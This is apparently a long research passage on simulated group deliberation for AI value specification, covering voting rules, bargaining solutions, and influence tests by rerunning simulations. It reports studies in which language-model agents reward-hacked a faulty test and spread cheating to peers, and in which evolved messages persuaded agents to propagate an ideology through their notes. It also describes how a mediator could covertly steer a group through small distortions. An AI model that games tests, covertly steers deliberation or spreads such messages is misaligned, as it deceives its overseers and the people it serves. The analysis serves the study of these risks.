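A mediator or filter powerful enough to prevent domination may also be able to dominate the group. This is the main objection to machine mediation, and a mediator might gain control through very small distortions. Suppose nine members share a view of 30, and the mediator's summary is always one point above their current view. If the members move halfway to the summary each round, they will reach 80 after 100 rounds, though no single summary was far enough off to attract attention.

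Experiments with people suggest that participants might not object to a facilitator that steers the outcome. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. Language-model facilitators did not significantly improve agreement or make participation more equal. Participants still preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome.

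Having members write down their opening views offers some protection. If members keep a 10 percent attachment to those views, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the drift in the example stops at 34.5. A designer could also use several mediators built by different people and let members compare their summaries, or limit a mediator to keeping time and managing the queue. A mediator limited this way has less power to steer the group, but can't do much about a member who manipulates others within their allotted time.

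### What equal influence costs

Most of these rules limit knowledgeable members as well as domineering ones. Suppose nine members independently estimate a quantity. Eight have a typical error of 20, and the ninth may be an expert with a typical error of 5. The table shows the typical error of the group's combined estimate.

| | Equal weights | Two-thirds of the weight on the supposed expert |
|---|---|---|
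| The expert is real | 6 | 4 |
| The expert is no better than the others | 7 | 14 |

Compared with deferring to a supposed expert, equal weights raise the group's error by about 2 points if the expert is real and lower it by about 7 if not. Deferring therefore lowers the average error only if the group identifies experts correctly more than about three-quarters of the time. That seems achievable in engineering, where people can check an expert's record, but much less so in ethics.

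A compromise is to treat experts as witnesses. In Citizens' Initiative Reviews, panelists question experts but write the conclusions themselves. A simulated group could give a fish biologist extra time to explain how fish respond to injury, but no extra influence over how much fish matter. Whether fish suffer falls between those two questions, so the biologist could still gain influence by persuading the group to treat it as purely biological.

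## Which decision rules protect minorities and discourage strategic voting?

If five members of a group honestly outvote the other four on each of ten questions, good rules of discussion can't help the four. What they get depends on how the group turns its votes into a decision. Most of what we know about this comes from proofs and worked examples, which show what behavior a rule rewards but not how people would behave under it.

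### Proportional chances voting

Under proportional chances voting, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The five win each question with probability 5/9, so over ten questions they win about 5.6 on average and the four win about 4.4. With a separate draw for each question, the four have about a 1 in 360 chance of losing all ten. They also have a 25 percent chance of winning more questions than the five, which the five might reasonably resent.

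Both sides can do better than these averages if they care about different questions. Suppose the four care most about four of the questions and the five about the other six. Each member gets 3 points for winning a question they care most about and 1 point for winning any other. If they leave everything to the draws, each of the four expects 8 points and each of the five about 12. If each side concedes the questions it cares less about, each of the four gets 12 and each of the five gets 18. Under majority rule, each of the five already gets the maximum of 22 points, so they have no reason to make this deal.

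### The moral parliament

The best-known defence of this rule comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you aren't sure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, then vote. Someone who is 90 percent sure of egoism and 10 percent sure of utilitarianism might live selfishly but give some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get it.

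Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and tentatively chose proportional chances voting as the parliament's rule. Its main attraction is that a bloc always gains from another vote. In a group of nine, a bloc of five gains nothing from a sixth vote under majority rule, but under proportional chances each extra vote raises its chance of winning by about 11 percentage points, so even a bloc of eight has a reason to offer the ninth member something in exchange for support.

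Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and prefer pork pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, and prefer linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry because nobody strongly objects to it, even though only ten delegates clearly favour it. This is a plausible guess about the bargaining, but they acknowledge that the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove it.

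In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom has the parliament's delegates bargain in the belief that the winning option will be drawn by lot, but the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this deception because a real draw would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects.

The trick suits imaginary delegates better than simulated people, because a designer can't simply stipulate that simulated people will remain ignorant of it for centuries. If they discovered that the draw was fake, they would go back to counting majorities. It is also hard to see how members could endorse a decision rule that depends on lying to them.

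The trick can also backfire when members believe it, as a participant pointed out in a 2014 LessWrong discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Suppose six of nine members favour three similar drafts, two members for each, and the other three favour a draft X that the six consider terrible. The six believe that X has a one-third chance however they divide their votes, so they see no reason to unite behind one draft. X then wins with three votes. If the six had known that the draft with the most votes would win, they would have united and won.

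### What a real draw would cost

A designer could avoid the deception by really drawing lots, but then a lone member who wants something awful has an 11 percent chance of getting it. Over ten questions, that member has a 69 percent chance of winning at least one. The others can offer the member concessions in exchange for their vote, but this rewards anyone who can convincingly pretend to want something awful.

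Repeated draws reduce the risk that one side gets everything, but a single draw between complete value specifications doesn't. In the 5 to 4 split, the four would have a 44 percent chance of deciding all ten questions and a 56 percent chance of deciding none. Dividing resources in proportion to votes avoids this risk. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving each cause a share that matches their confidence in the theories behind it. A group could give 4/9 of the AI's effort to the minority's causes, but it can't divide a question such as whether the AI may ever deceive people.

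Random draws also make the agenda more important. If members can raise a question again after losing, someone with a 1 in 9 chance per draw has a 91 percent chance of winning at least once in 20 attempts. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions mostly to common sense. They note that a single decision covering everything would let delegates make every useful trade, but think it would be far too complicated for a person to work out. A simulated group with centuries to deliberate might be able to do it.

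Another participant in the 2014 discussion said that a system combining several sets of values might design a successor that represents only some of them. A motion to do so could make all later ones irrelevant, and everyone the successor represents would favour it. If the five proposed to exclude the four from all further votes, proportional chances voting would give that motion a 56 percent chance of passing. The designer would have to forbid such motions from the start.

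### Random dictatorship

Without the bargaining, proportional chances voting works like random dictatorship, in which the group draws one ballot and adopts its first choice. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then the voter gets their listed first choice.

Adding chance to a voting rule offers a limited way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules without chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considered all rules that turn members' rankings, without ties, into probabilities for each option. He showed that if members can never gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a random mixture of procedures that each either use only one member's ballot or restrict the outcome to two fixed options. An example of the second kind is drawing two drafts from a hat and holding a majority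 vote between them.

That example also shows that a rule can encourage honest voting without protecting minorities. Majority voting on a single yes-or-no question gives members no reason to lie, but the four still lose all ten.

Gibbard showed that, with three or more drafts, only random dictatorship remains if the rule must also never choose a draft that everyone ranks below the same alternative. The members' chances of being picked as dictator need not be equal. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proved that rules that limit the role of chance and respect unanimous agreement are either dictatorial or open to manipulation.

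Gibbard thought these honest rules were grossly defective, partly because they miss good compromises. Suppose five members want draft A and four want draft B. Each values their own draft at 1, the other side's at 0, and a compromise C at 0.7. A random ballot gives each of the five an expected value of 0.56 and each of the four 0.44, so everyone would be better off with C. But if all nine agree to vote for C, a supporter of A can raise their own expected value from 0.70 to 0.73 by secretly voting for A instead. If everyone goes back to their own draft, C can no longer win. Gibbard used a case much like this one to prove that no honest rule for three or more options can always avoid such waste, unless one fixed member decides everything.

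The moral parliament therefore needs something that random dictatorship lacks, namely a way to enforce agreements, which is harder with secret ballots.

The rule also needs a way to break ties when the chosen member is indifferent between two drafts. A coin toss might select the one that the other eight dislike. A second randomly chosen member could break the tie without giving anyone a reason to lie, but everyone might prefer some other lottery over the drafts to the one this creates. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when members may be indifferent, no version of the rule is both efficient and resistant to strategic voting, even under a much weaker definition of resistance.

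Random dictatorship also doesn't protect against near-duplicates. If six copies of one member join a group of nine, the chance of drawing that member or a copy rises from 11 to 47 percent.

### Bargaining before a lottery

In January 2010, Dai proposed on LessWrong representing a group by combining a lottery with enforceable bargains. The designers would build one AI for each member, with that member's utility function, and set a date on which one AI, chosen at random, would take control of the universe. Until then, the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing their agreements. If they all reached an agreement, it wouldn't matter which AI the lottery chose. Dai later found that Yudkowsky had mentioned a very similar idea.

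The lottery is the disagreement point here, and it gives each member an equal chance. But one reader pointed out that a member could exaggerate when programming their AI. Someone whose ideal amount of X is 6 could build an AI that aims for 12 but would accept 6 in return for concessions on something else. Dai agreed that this was a problem, and a standard one in bargaining theory.

Members might also make threats, for instance to do something monstrous if they win the lottery. To make such threats ineffective, Dai suggested that each AI should treat any outcome worse for its member than the lottery as exactly as bad as the lottery. That should work, but it could make the AIs careless. An AI built this way would consider a deal with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe no worse than one with a 10 percent risk of falling back on the lottery.

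### Two ways to divide the gains

Cooperative bargaining theory skips the negotiation and calculates a fair agreement directly. Let uᵢ be the value of an agreement to member i, and dᵢ the value to that member of the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares each gain with the largest one that was possible. Let bᵢ be the most that member i could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than the disagreement point. The solution is the best agreement that gives every member the same share of their largest possible gain:

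(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂) = … = (uₙ − dₙ)/(bₙ − dₙ)

The table applies both rules to the ten questions, assuming that every question matters equally to everyone. The first number in each cell is the average number of questions the larger side wins.

| Rule | 5 against 4, failure worth nothing to anyone | 5 against 4, failure as good as 4 wins for the five | 8 against 1, failure worth nothing to anyone |
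|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 to 0 | 10 to 0 | 10 to 0 |
| Nash | 5.6 to 4.4 | 7.3 to 2.7 | 8.9 to 1.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5 to 5 | 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 |

In the first column, Nash gives the same averages as proportional chances voting. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for two options when failing to agree would be as bad for each side as losing. Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't depend on the size of the two sides, so one eccentric wins as many questions as the eight members who disagree. Whether that counts as protecting a minority or as capture by one member probably depends on what the eccentric wants.

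In the second column, the four lose well over a third of their wins under either rule because failure has become less bad for the five, so the results depend heavily on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply bargaining to moral theories, where nothing determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several possible disagreement points, including the random dictator lottery and a point at which each theory gets its worst available result. A simulated group does need a real fallback, but somebody has to choose it, and that person may favour one side.

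A terrible fallback also skews the result. Suppose everyone dies if the group fails to agree. Eight members value draft A at 11, draft B at 10 and death at 0. The ninth values B at 1 and both A and death at 0. The Nash bargaining solution is then B outright, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B a 92 percent chance. The eight give way because they have so much to lose if there is no agreement, and the ninth gets this power just by finding A intolerable.

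Whoever decides which questions a group settles together can also influence the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She gives equal credence to two theories, and the choice that matters much more under one theory matters much less under the other. If she makes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she makes them together, it is to follow each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory.

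Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than one version of maximizing expected moral value. One of their reasons is that, if each theory values its cause in proportion to the money it gets, Nash bargaining rates splitting a budget between two causes the same as tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget. Most people who want to split the money wouldn't be as happy with the coin toss.

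### Kosoy's two-step procedure

Kosoy prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky because of cases like that of X, the person whom a big bloc wants to punish. She takes everyone's death as the disagreement point, since that is what she expects from an unaligned AI. Suppose death is worth 0 to everybody. X's life is worth 10 without punishment, and this falls steadily to 0 at full punishment. For each member of the bloc, life is worth 9 without punishing X and 10 with full punishment. X then gets:

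| Members of the bloc | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 9.1 |

The Nash bargaining solution completely protects X, the person a bloc wants to punish, when the bloc is small, but hardly at all when it is large. This is because the product it maximizes includes a gain for every person who enjoys the punishment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allows a little punishment whatever the bloc's size. Kosoy warned that this result could fail if people's best possible gains are very unequal.

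She then suggested a procedure that could protect X fully. It begins by replacing each member's utility function with one that ignores what happens to the other members:

vᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

Here xᵢ is everything member i experiences, x₋ᵢ is everything the other members experience, and y is whatever nobody can observe directly. The new function treats the other members' experiences as already perfect by member i's standards, whatever they really are. The procedure has two steps:

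1. The members bargain using the new functions, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
2. They bargain again using their real utility functions, with the result of the first step as the new disagreement point.

In the first step the bloc has nothing to gain from punishing X, so X gets 10. In the second step X can't fall below 10, so the bloc can't punish X, whatever its size. The two sides can still make trades that benefit both.

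A commenter objected that a member might want their own experience to include an exact simulation of X suffering, in which case ignoring other people's experiences would no longer separate the member's experience from X's. Kosoy hoped that a different mathematical treatment of minds and computations would solve this, but admitted it was unclear whether one would.

Members with very unusual values can also block agreement. If even one person prefers death to every deal the others could accept, no agreement is possible, so Kosoy thought that ordinary bargaining, under either solution, might have to filter such people out. A commenter thought such people almost certainly exist and saw no principled way to decide whom to filter. Kosoy expected the two-step procedure to need much less filtering, and suggested that it might keep the remaining outliers but ignore their preferences about y. That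 is gentler than removing them, but someone would still have to decide who counts as an outlier.

### Could AI lawyers keep members honest?

Both bargaining solutions assume that the designer knows everyone's real utilities, but members have reasons to misstate them. Kosoy suggested giving each member a virtual AI lawyer to make the best possible case for them. Members would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would lose their advantage.

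Dai objected that the lawyers would inherit their clients' reasons to lie. If a lawyer claims that a mediocre deal is worse than death for its client, the bargaining rule has to exclude that deal, and the client may get a better one. But if several lawyers do this, there may be no deals left. Dai argued that lawyers would keep lying until the gain from a further lie balanced the added risk of failure, so the chance that everyone dies couldn't be zero.

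A small example supports most of this argument. Two lawyers divide 100 units, and each claims that its client would rather die than accept less than some minimum, either 40 or 60. If both claim 40, they split the units equally. If one claims 60 and the other 40, each client gets the amount claimed. If both claim 60, there is no deal. In the equilibrium where both lawyers follow the same strategy, each claims 60 a fifth of the time if failure is worth 0 to each client, so they fail to reach a deal 4 percent of the time. If failure is worth 20 to each client, they claim 60 a third of the time and fail 11 percent of the time. This matches Dai's prediction that a milder fallback would lead to more lying and more failures. The lawyers would never fail if one always claimed 40, but the other could then claim 60 every time and get the larger share for its client.

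Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a very satisfactory solution. Her alternatives included lie detectors, inferring people's values from what they did before they had a reason to mislead the AI, and inspecting uploaded minds directly. She noted that lie detectors might miss people who have deceived themselves. Inspection suits a simulated group best, since its members are already models in a computer, but it would need a reliable way to read someone's values from a model of their brain.

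### Supermajorities, vetoes and protected rights

A simpler way to protect the four is to require more than five votes. Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs six of the nine, so the five can't impose anything alone, but the group may fail to reach a decision. If each member were equally likely to favour either of two answers, independently of the others, neither answer would reach six votes on about 49 percent of questions. Under unanimity, the group would fail to agree on more than 99 percent. When the group failed to agree, the fallback would apply, and if it suited the five, the four would have gained nothing by blocking.

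A two-thirds rule also protects the four less than it appears to. The five need only one more vote, and if the four compete to provide it, one may accept very little and leave the other three with nothing. The rule doesn't stabilize the division of 90 units among nine members either, because any eight can still take the ninth's share. Only giving every member a veto prevents that, but each member then has a reason to hold out for more, and a stubborn member who would have lost 8 to 1 under majority rule can block any decision.

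Protected rights avoid most of the hold-out problem because they are narrower. A rule that nobody may simulate X without X's consent lets X refuse to be simulated, but not block an agreement about animals. It is difficult to decide which rights to protect. If the designer writes the list, the designer's values enter the specification, and if the group writes it by majority vote, the five can leave out whatever the four most need. Kosoy's first step is a middle way, because it derives a minimum for each person from that person's own values. People can still trade what they have above or below that minimum if everyone affected agrees.

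### The rules compared

The table applies to a group of nine. All these rules use members' final views, so none distinguishes sincere converts from manipulated ones. Some do limit how much a persuasive member gains from each convert.

| Rule | Stubborn member | Persuasive member | Bloc | Strategic voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One vote, easily outvoted | Needs four converts to win everything | Five members win everything | Honest between two options, but open to agenda tactics with more |
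| Median on one scale | Little effect unless the others have already moved | Needs four converts to set the result | Five members set the result | No gain from lying if preferences are single-peaked |
| Random dictatorship | An 11 percent chance of winning | Gains 11 points per convert | Power matches its size | No gain from lying if nobody is indifferent |
| Proportional chances with bargaining | An 11 percent chance, plus any concessions | Gains 11 points per convert and may talk others into bad deals | Power matches its size, but small minorities can bargain | Can gain by exaggerating demands |
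| Nash bargaining | Strong if failure costs them little | Can change what others value | Power grows with its size | Can gain by calling acceptable deals worse than failure |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining | Strong, even when alone | Can change what others value | Size matters much less | Same lie as under Nash |
| Two-thirds majority | Can't block alone | Needs five converts to win, or three to block | Six members win, four can block | Can sell a decisive vote |
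| Unanimity | Can block everything | Must convert everyone to win | Can't impose anything, but can block | Can gain by holding out |
| Protected rights, added to another rule | Can't override a right | Can persuade people to waive their rights | Can't override a right | Can still misreport on everything else |

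## Can copying and rerunning the simulation expose or prevent domination?

Rerunning a simulation might separate sincere converts from manipulated ones, which voting rules can't do. The designer can restart a deliberation, leave one member out, give an argument to a different speaker, change the speaking order, erase memories, or run many groups that never meet. Nobody can do this with a real committee, because its members remember the first attempt.

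In QACI and in Christiano's proposal, though, the deliberation may never run, so a designer would have to write the reruns into the value specification rather than watch them and make corrections. Nearly all the evidence on how well reruns work comes from groups of language models, which are easy to restart.

### Removing one member

A simple measure of a member's influence is how much the output changes when the designer removes that member and runs the deliberation again. If the output varies from run to run, the designer has to compare averages:

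influence of member i = average output of the full group − average output without member i

Suppose the group's weight for animal welfare varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 10 points. To measure one member's influence to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence, the designer needs about 190 reruns with the member and 190 without. Testing all nine members takes about 1,900 reruns, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

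Removing a member also removes their vote. In the original group of nine, removing the member at 90 lowers the median from 30 to 25 even if nobody has spoken. To measure persuasion alone, the designer could let the member vote but not speak.

Allies can hide each other's influence. In the averaging model, two members who never move from 100 will bring seven open members to 100, but so will either of them alone. Removing one doesn't change the result, so each appears to have no influence. To detect their influence, the designer would have to remove both together, and there are 36 possible pairs among nine members.

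A large influence isn't necessarily a bad one. This test would rate Juror 8 the most dangerous person in *12 Angry Men*, even though he wins the others over by argument. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, removed agents from debates between stronger and weaker language models. Removing a strong agent lowered the group's accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and removing a weak one raised it in seven of nine. They could tell good influence from bad because the questions had known answers, but questions about values don't have them.

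Cui and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, in which they finished the debate and then asked the remaining agents to disregard one member. The result was often, but not always, similar to rerunning the debate without that member. In three-agent debates on mathematics problems, rerunning without the strong agent left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76 percent, while asking the others to disregard it raised accuracy to 81 percent. A full rerun is safer, since a member who has heard an argument may be unable to set it aside.

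### Changing the speaker or the order

A designer can run the speaker test by showing members the same words under a different name. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a similar test on three small open models. They swapped the labels on two messages, so that an agent saw another agent's answer as its own earlier one. On average, this multiplied the agent's odds of choosing that answer over the rival one by between two and four. Moving the message to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

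Labels describing the speaker also mattered. In all three models, changing a speaker's stated record on similar questions from poor to strong had more effect than changing the speaker's description from an ordinary member of the public to a professor. Giving weight to a good record seems reasonable, so a result that changes with the speaker's label isn't always a sign of capture.

Speaking order can have a large effect on whose answer a group adopts. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering 798 multiple-choice questions. In cases where the two sides disagreed beforehand and the group ended up with one side's answer, that answer was the stronger model's 80 percent of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 59 percent when it spoke last.

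Xu and colleagues also changed the agents' personalities. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable raised its share from 59 to 68 percent and made the group slightly more accurate. Telling the weaker models to be less agreeable raised their influence and made the group less accurate. The less agreeable side gained influence whether or not it was right. A designer could test for this by making one member more accommodating and seeing whether their view still prevails, although the altered member is arguably a different person.

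The effect of speaking order may fade as a debate goes on. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early in the debate, all the agents leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but this lean had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Nine members can speak in 362,880 orders, so a designer would have to test a random sample instead of every order.

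### How much the verdict varies anyway

If a simulation contains no randomness, an exact rerun gives the same output. This doesn't make the output reliable, because a trivial change to the question might have produced a different output.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. In a fully deterministic setup, exact reruns were identical. But when the researchers used 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting, the discussions drifted apart, and the committees often reached different decisions. When the agents judged the question once without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to the wording, so deliberation seems to have magnified small differences.

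Repeated runs of the same committee of commercial models diverged, even with the models set to be as predictable as possible. On one health policy question, the growth rates that Shimao and colleagues report imply that the gap between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles, and about fivefold when they used five different models. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed this growth in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. Removing the special instructions for the chair, who drew the discussion together, also tended to slow it.

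*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) looked more closely at how a small difference grows. Its committee also had five agents and 20 rounds, and had to choose between three ways of paying for universal health care. The model wrote one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, always choosing the one it scored highest. The researchers nudged the model's internal state both when the top two tokens were nearly tied and when one was clearly ahead. The nudge changed the text within the next ten tokens in 12 percent of the near-ties and in none of the other cases.

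They then let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. All 15 continued to differ in wording, but only four changed the committee's preferences or decision, and three of those ended with a different final decision. Sixteen unaltered replays matched the original exactly. The researchers chose the cases and nudges deliberately and used one small model, so three out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often accidents change a verdict. The results do show that changing one token can change the final decision, though often it doesn't.

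The removal test is hard to interpret because taking out a member changes every later message, and the verdict may flip for reasons unrelated to that member's power. A designer could check how often harmless rewordings flip the verdict. If they flip it about as often as removal does, a flip after removal is little evidence of the member's power.

### A thousand copies and a filter

Rewording the question can also help. In QACI, a copied user passes notes to a fresh copy. Leake suggests putting slightly different questions to 1,000 copies and filtering out garbled answers, which should work well against accidents. The process would then depend on a few copies only at the very start.

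But a persuasive bad idea isn't garbled, so such a filter would let it through, and Leake admitted having no answer to that. A commenter imagined someone else in the simulated world building a hostile AI that takes control of the answer. Leake wondered whether the copies could check one another, but thought the AI could probably hack them.

Christiano worked on a similar problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. He worried that a long process made of many small decisions would almost certainly contain a few bad ones. He proposed drawing three agents who talk for a while and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

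Suppose each agent goes wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least two of the three then go wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so a majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. This assumes that the good agents can recognize each other's proposals as good. If they can't, and the group just picks a proposal at random, the error rate remains 10 percent. Recognition can be hard when many different answers are acceptable. Christiano gave the example of agents who choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If those with good answers can't agree with each other, no vote will bring the error rate below 1 percent.

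The method also needs agents of roughly equal ability. In a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence, Christiano expected the superintelligence to have far too much influence despite being outnumbered. The same would be true of a much more skilled persuader in a simulated group. Voting also makes errors more likely on any question that agents usually get wrong. If each agent is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

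### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one person share that person's blind spots, so their errors won't be independent. The table shows how often a majority errs when each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the middle row, a single argument misleads every copy in 5 percent of cases, and the remaining errors are independent.

| | One copy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 1,001 |
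|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 10% | 2.8% | Practically 0 |
| Half the errors shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Errors can even overlap so that the majority is wrong more often than a single copy. If exactly two of the three copies err whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority never errs more than twice as often as the average member of the group.

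For estimates, there is a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth. If the errors of n members have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes, where a persistent correlation stops extra agents from making the decision steadily more reliable.

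Different language models' errors are highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and by the same formula a thousand would be equivalent to 1.69. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

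Better members might not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Human copies would differ from language models in many ways, but a thousand copies of one person would probably have even more in common than a group of different models.

Contact between the copies makes the problem worse. Batra and colleagues compared groups of three agents who debated a question with groups who reconsidered it for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, while three separate agents were equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1. In three-round debates, discussion improved accuracy by at most about one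 percentage point over a simple vote on the opening answers. It also led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often than separate reflection did. A designer who wants copies to check each other therefore has a good reason to keep them apart until the end.

### How a bad idea spreads

Leake thought it unlikely that an idea would take over the network of copies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best study of how easily bad conduct spreads among agents that share their work. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In many of the experiments, agents could read a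 record of their teammates' code.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw in the record a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Leake's filter would need to delete bad answers, since marking them as bad might not be enough, but Vaid didn't test whether deletion works.

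Vaid also put 256 agents in a network for five rounds, with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12 percent.

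Most of these experiments used a single model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The cheat was also unusually tempting because it was the only way to pass. Accepting a bad moral argument brings no such reward, although hearing that everyone else has accepted it might sway simulated people similarly.

Erasing agents' memories seems to help. Agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they remembered it, compared with 32 percent for agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so little of the effect remained.

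Notes can still carry an idea that is designed to spread through them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a chain much like QACI, in which an agent exchanges messages with another, then loses all memory except what it wrote in its files. They used a language model to evolve messages that persuade agents to record an ideology and pass it on, and some survived ten steps largely intact. Others kept spreading while their content changed. One that began by promoting American dominance ended up being about the Linux operating system. A copy late in such a chain might pass on an idea that nobody ever argued for.

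Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning made agents almost immune. The designer of a simulated group could include such a warning. But people with sincere moral convictions also want others to spread those convictions, so the warning might make members suspicious of honest reformers too.

A stricter precaution is to run 1,000 separate chains. If each step has a one in a million chance of an accident, about 370 of the chains would get through a million steps without one. An idea that took over one chain couldn't reach the others, but the chains also couldn't correct each other's mistakes. And if the original person is prone to believing a certain bad argument, many chains might discover it independently.

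### Turning many verdicts into one

Separate groups' verdicts still have to be combined into a single output. Suppose 100 groups deliberate about animal welfare, and 60 reach a verdict of 20 while 40 reach a verdict of 80. The median is 20 and the average is 44, which no group chose. Groups that know their verdicts will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate, just as individual members do.

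Agreement between the groups would be reassuring only if they differed in the right ways. If the same persuasive member sits in all 100, every group may reach that member's view. A designer could instead divide 900 people into 100 groups of nine, so that nobody can dominate more than one group. This protects against one exceptionally persuasive person, but not against a link between persuasiveness and opinion. If fluent speakers mostly favour a low weight, for example, they could still win in most of the groups.

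Reruns also give power to whoever decides when to stop. Someone who keeps rerunning the simulation will probably get even an unlikely verdict eventually, and could then present that run as the real one. To prevent this, the value specification would have to fix in advance the number of reruns and the method of combining their results.

### Is it wrong to restart people?

The 1,900 reruns needed to test nine members involve about 15,000 simulated lives. If each deliberation lasts a century, those lives add up to roughly 1.5 million years of experience, most of it lived by people the designer created for a test and then switched off. Some tests would also deliberately expose these people to a manipulator.

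A commenter on QACI asked what happens to the copies of the user afterwards. They could be stored and live on later, or the AI could recompute them, since Leake pointed out that the process is deterministic. Leake, as the person being copied, also said that ending the copies would probably be acceptable in return for a better chance of saving the world, but this form of consent covers only Leake's own copies.

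Consent given beforehand is harder to rely on in a long deliberation. A QACI copy loses a few hours or days when it ends, which might be like forgetting an afternoon. Someone who has spent a century in a simulated group has new friendships and convictions, and may no longer accept what their earlier self agreed to.

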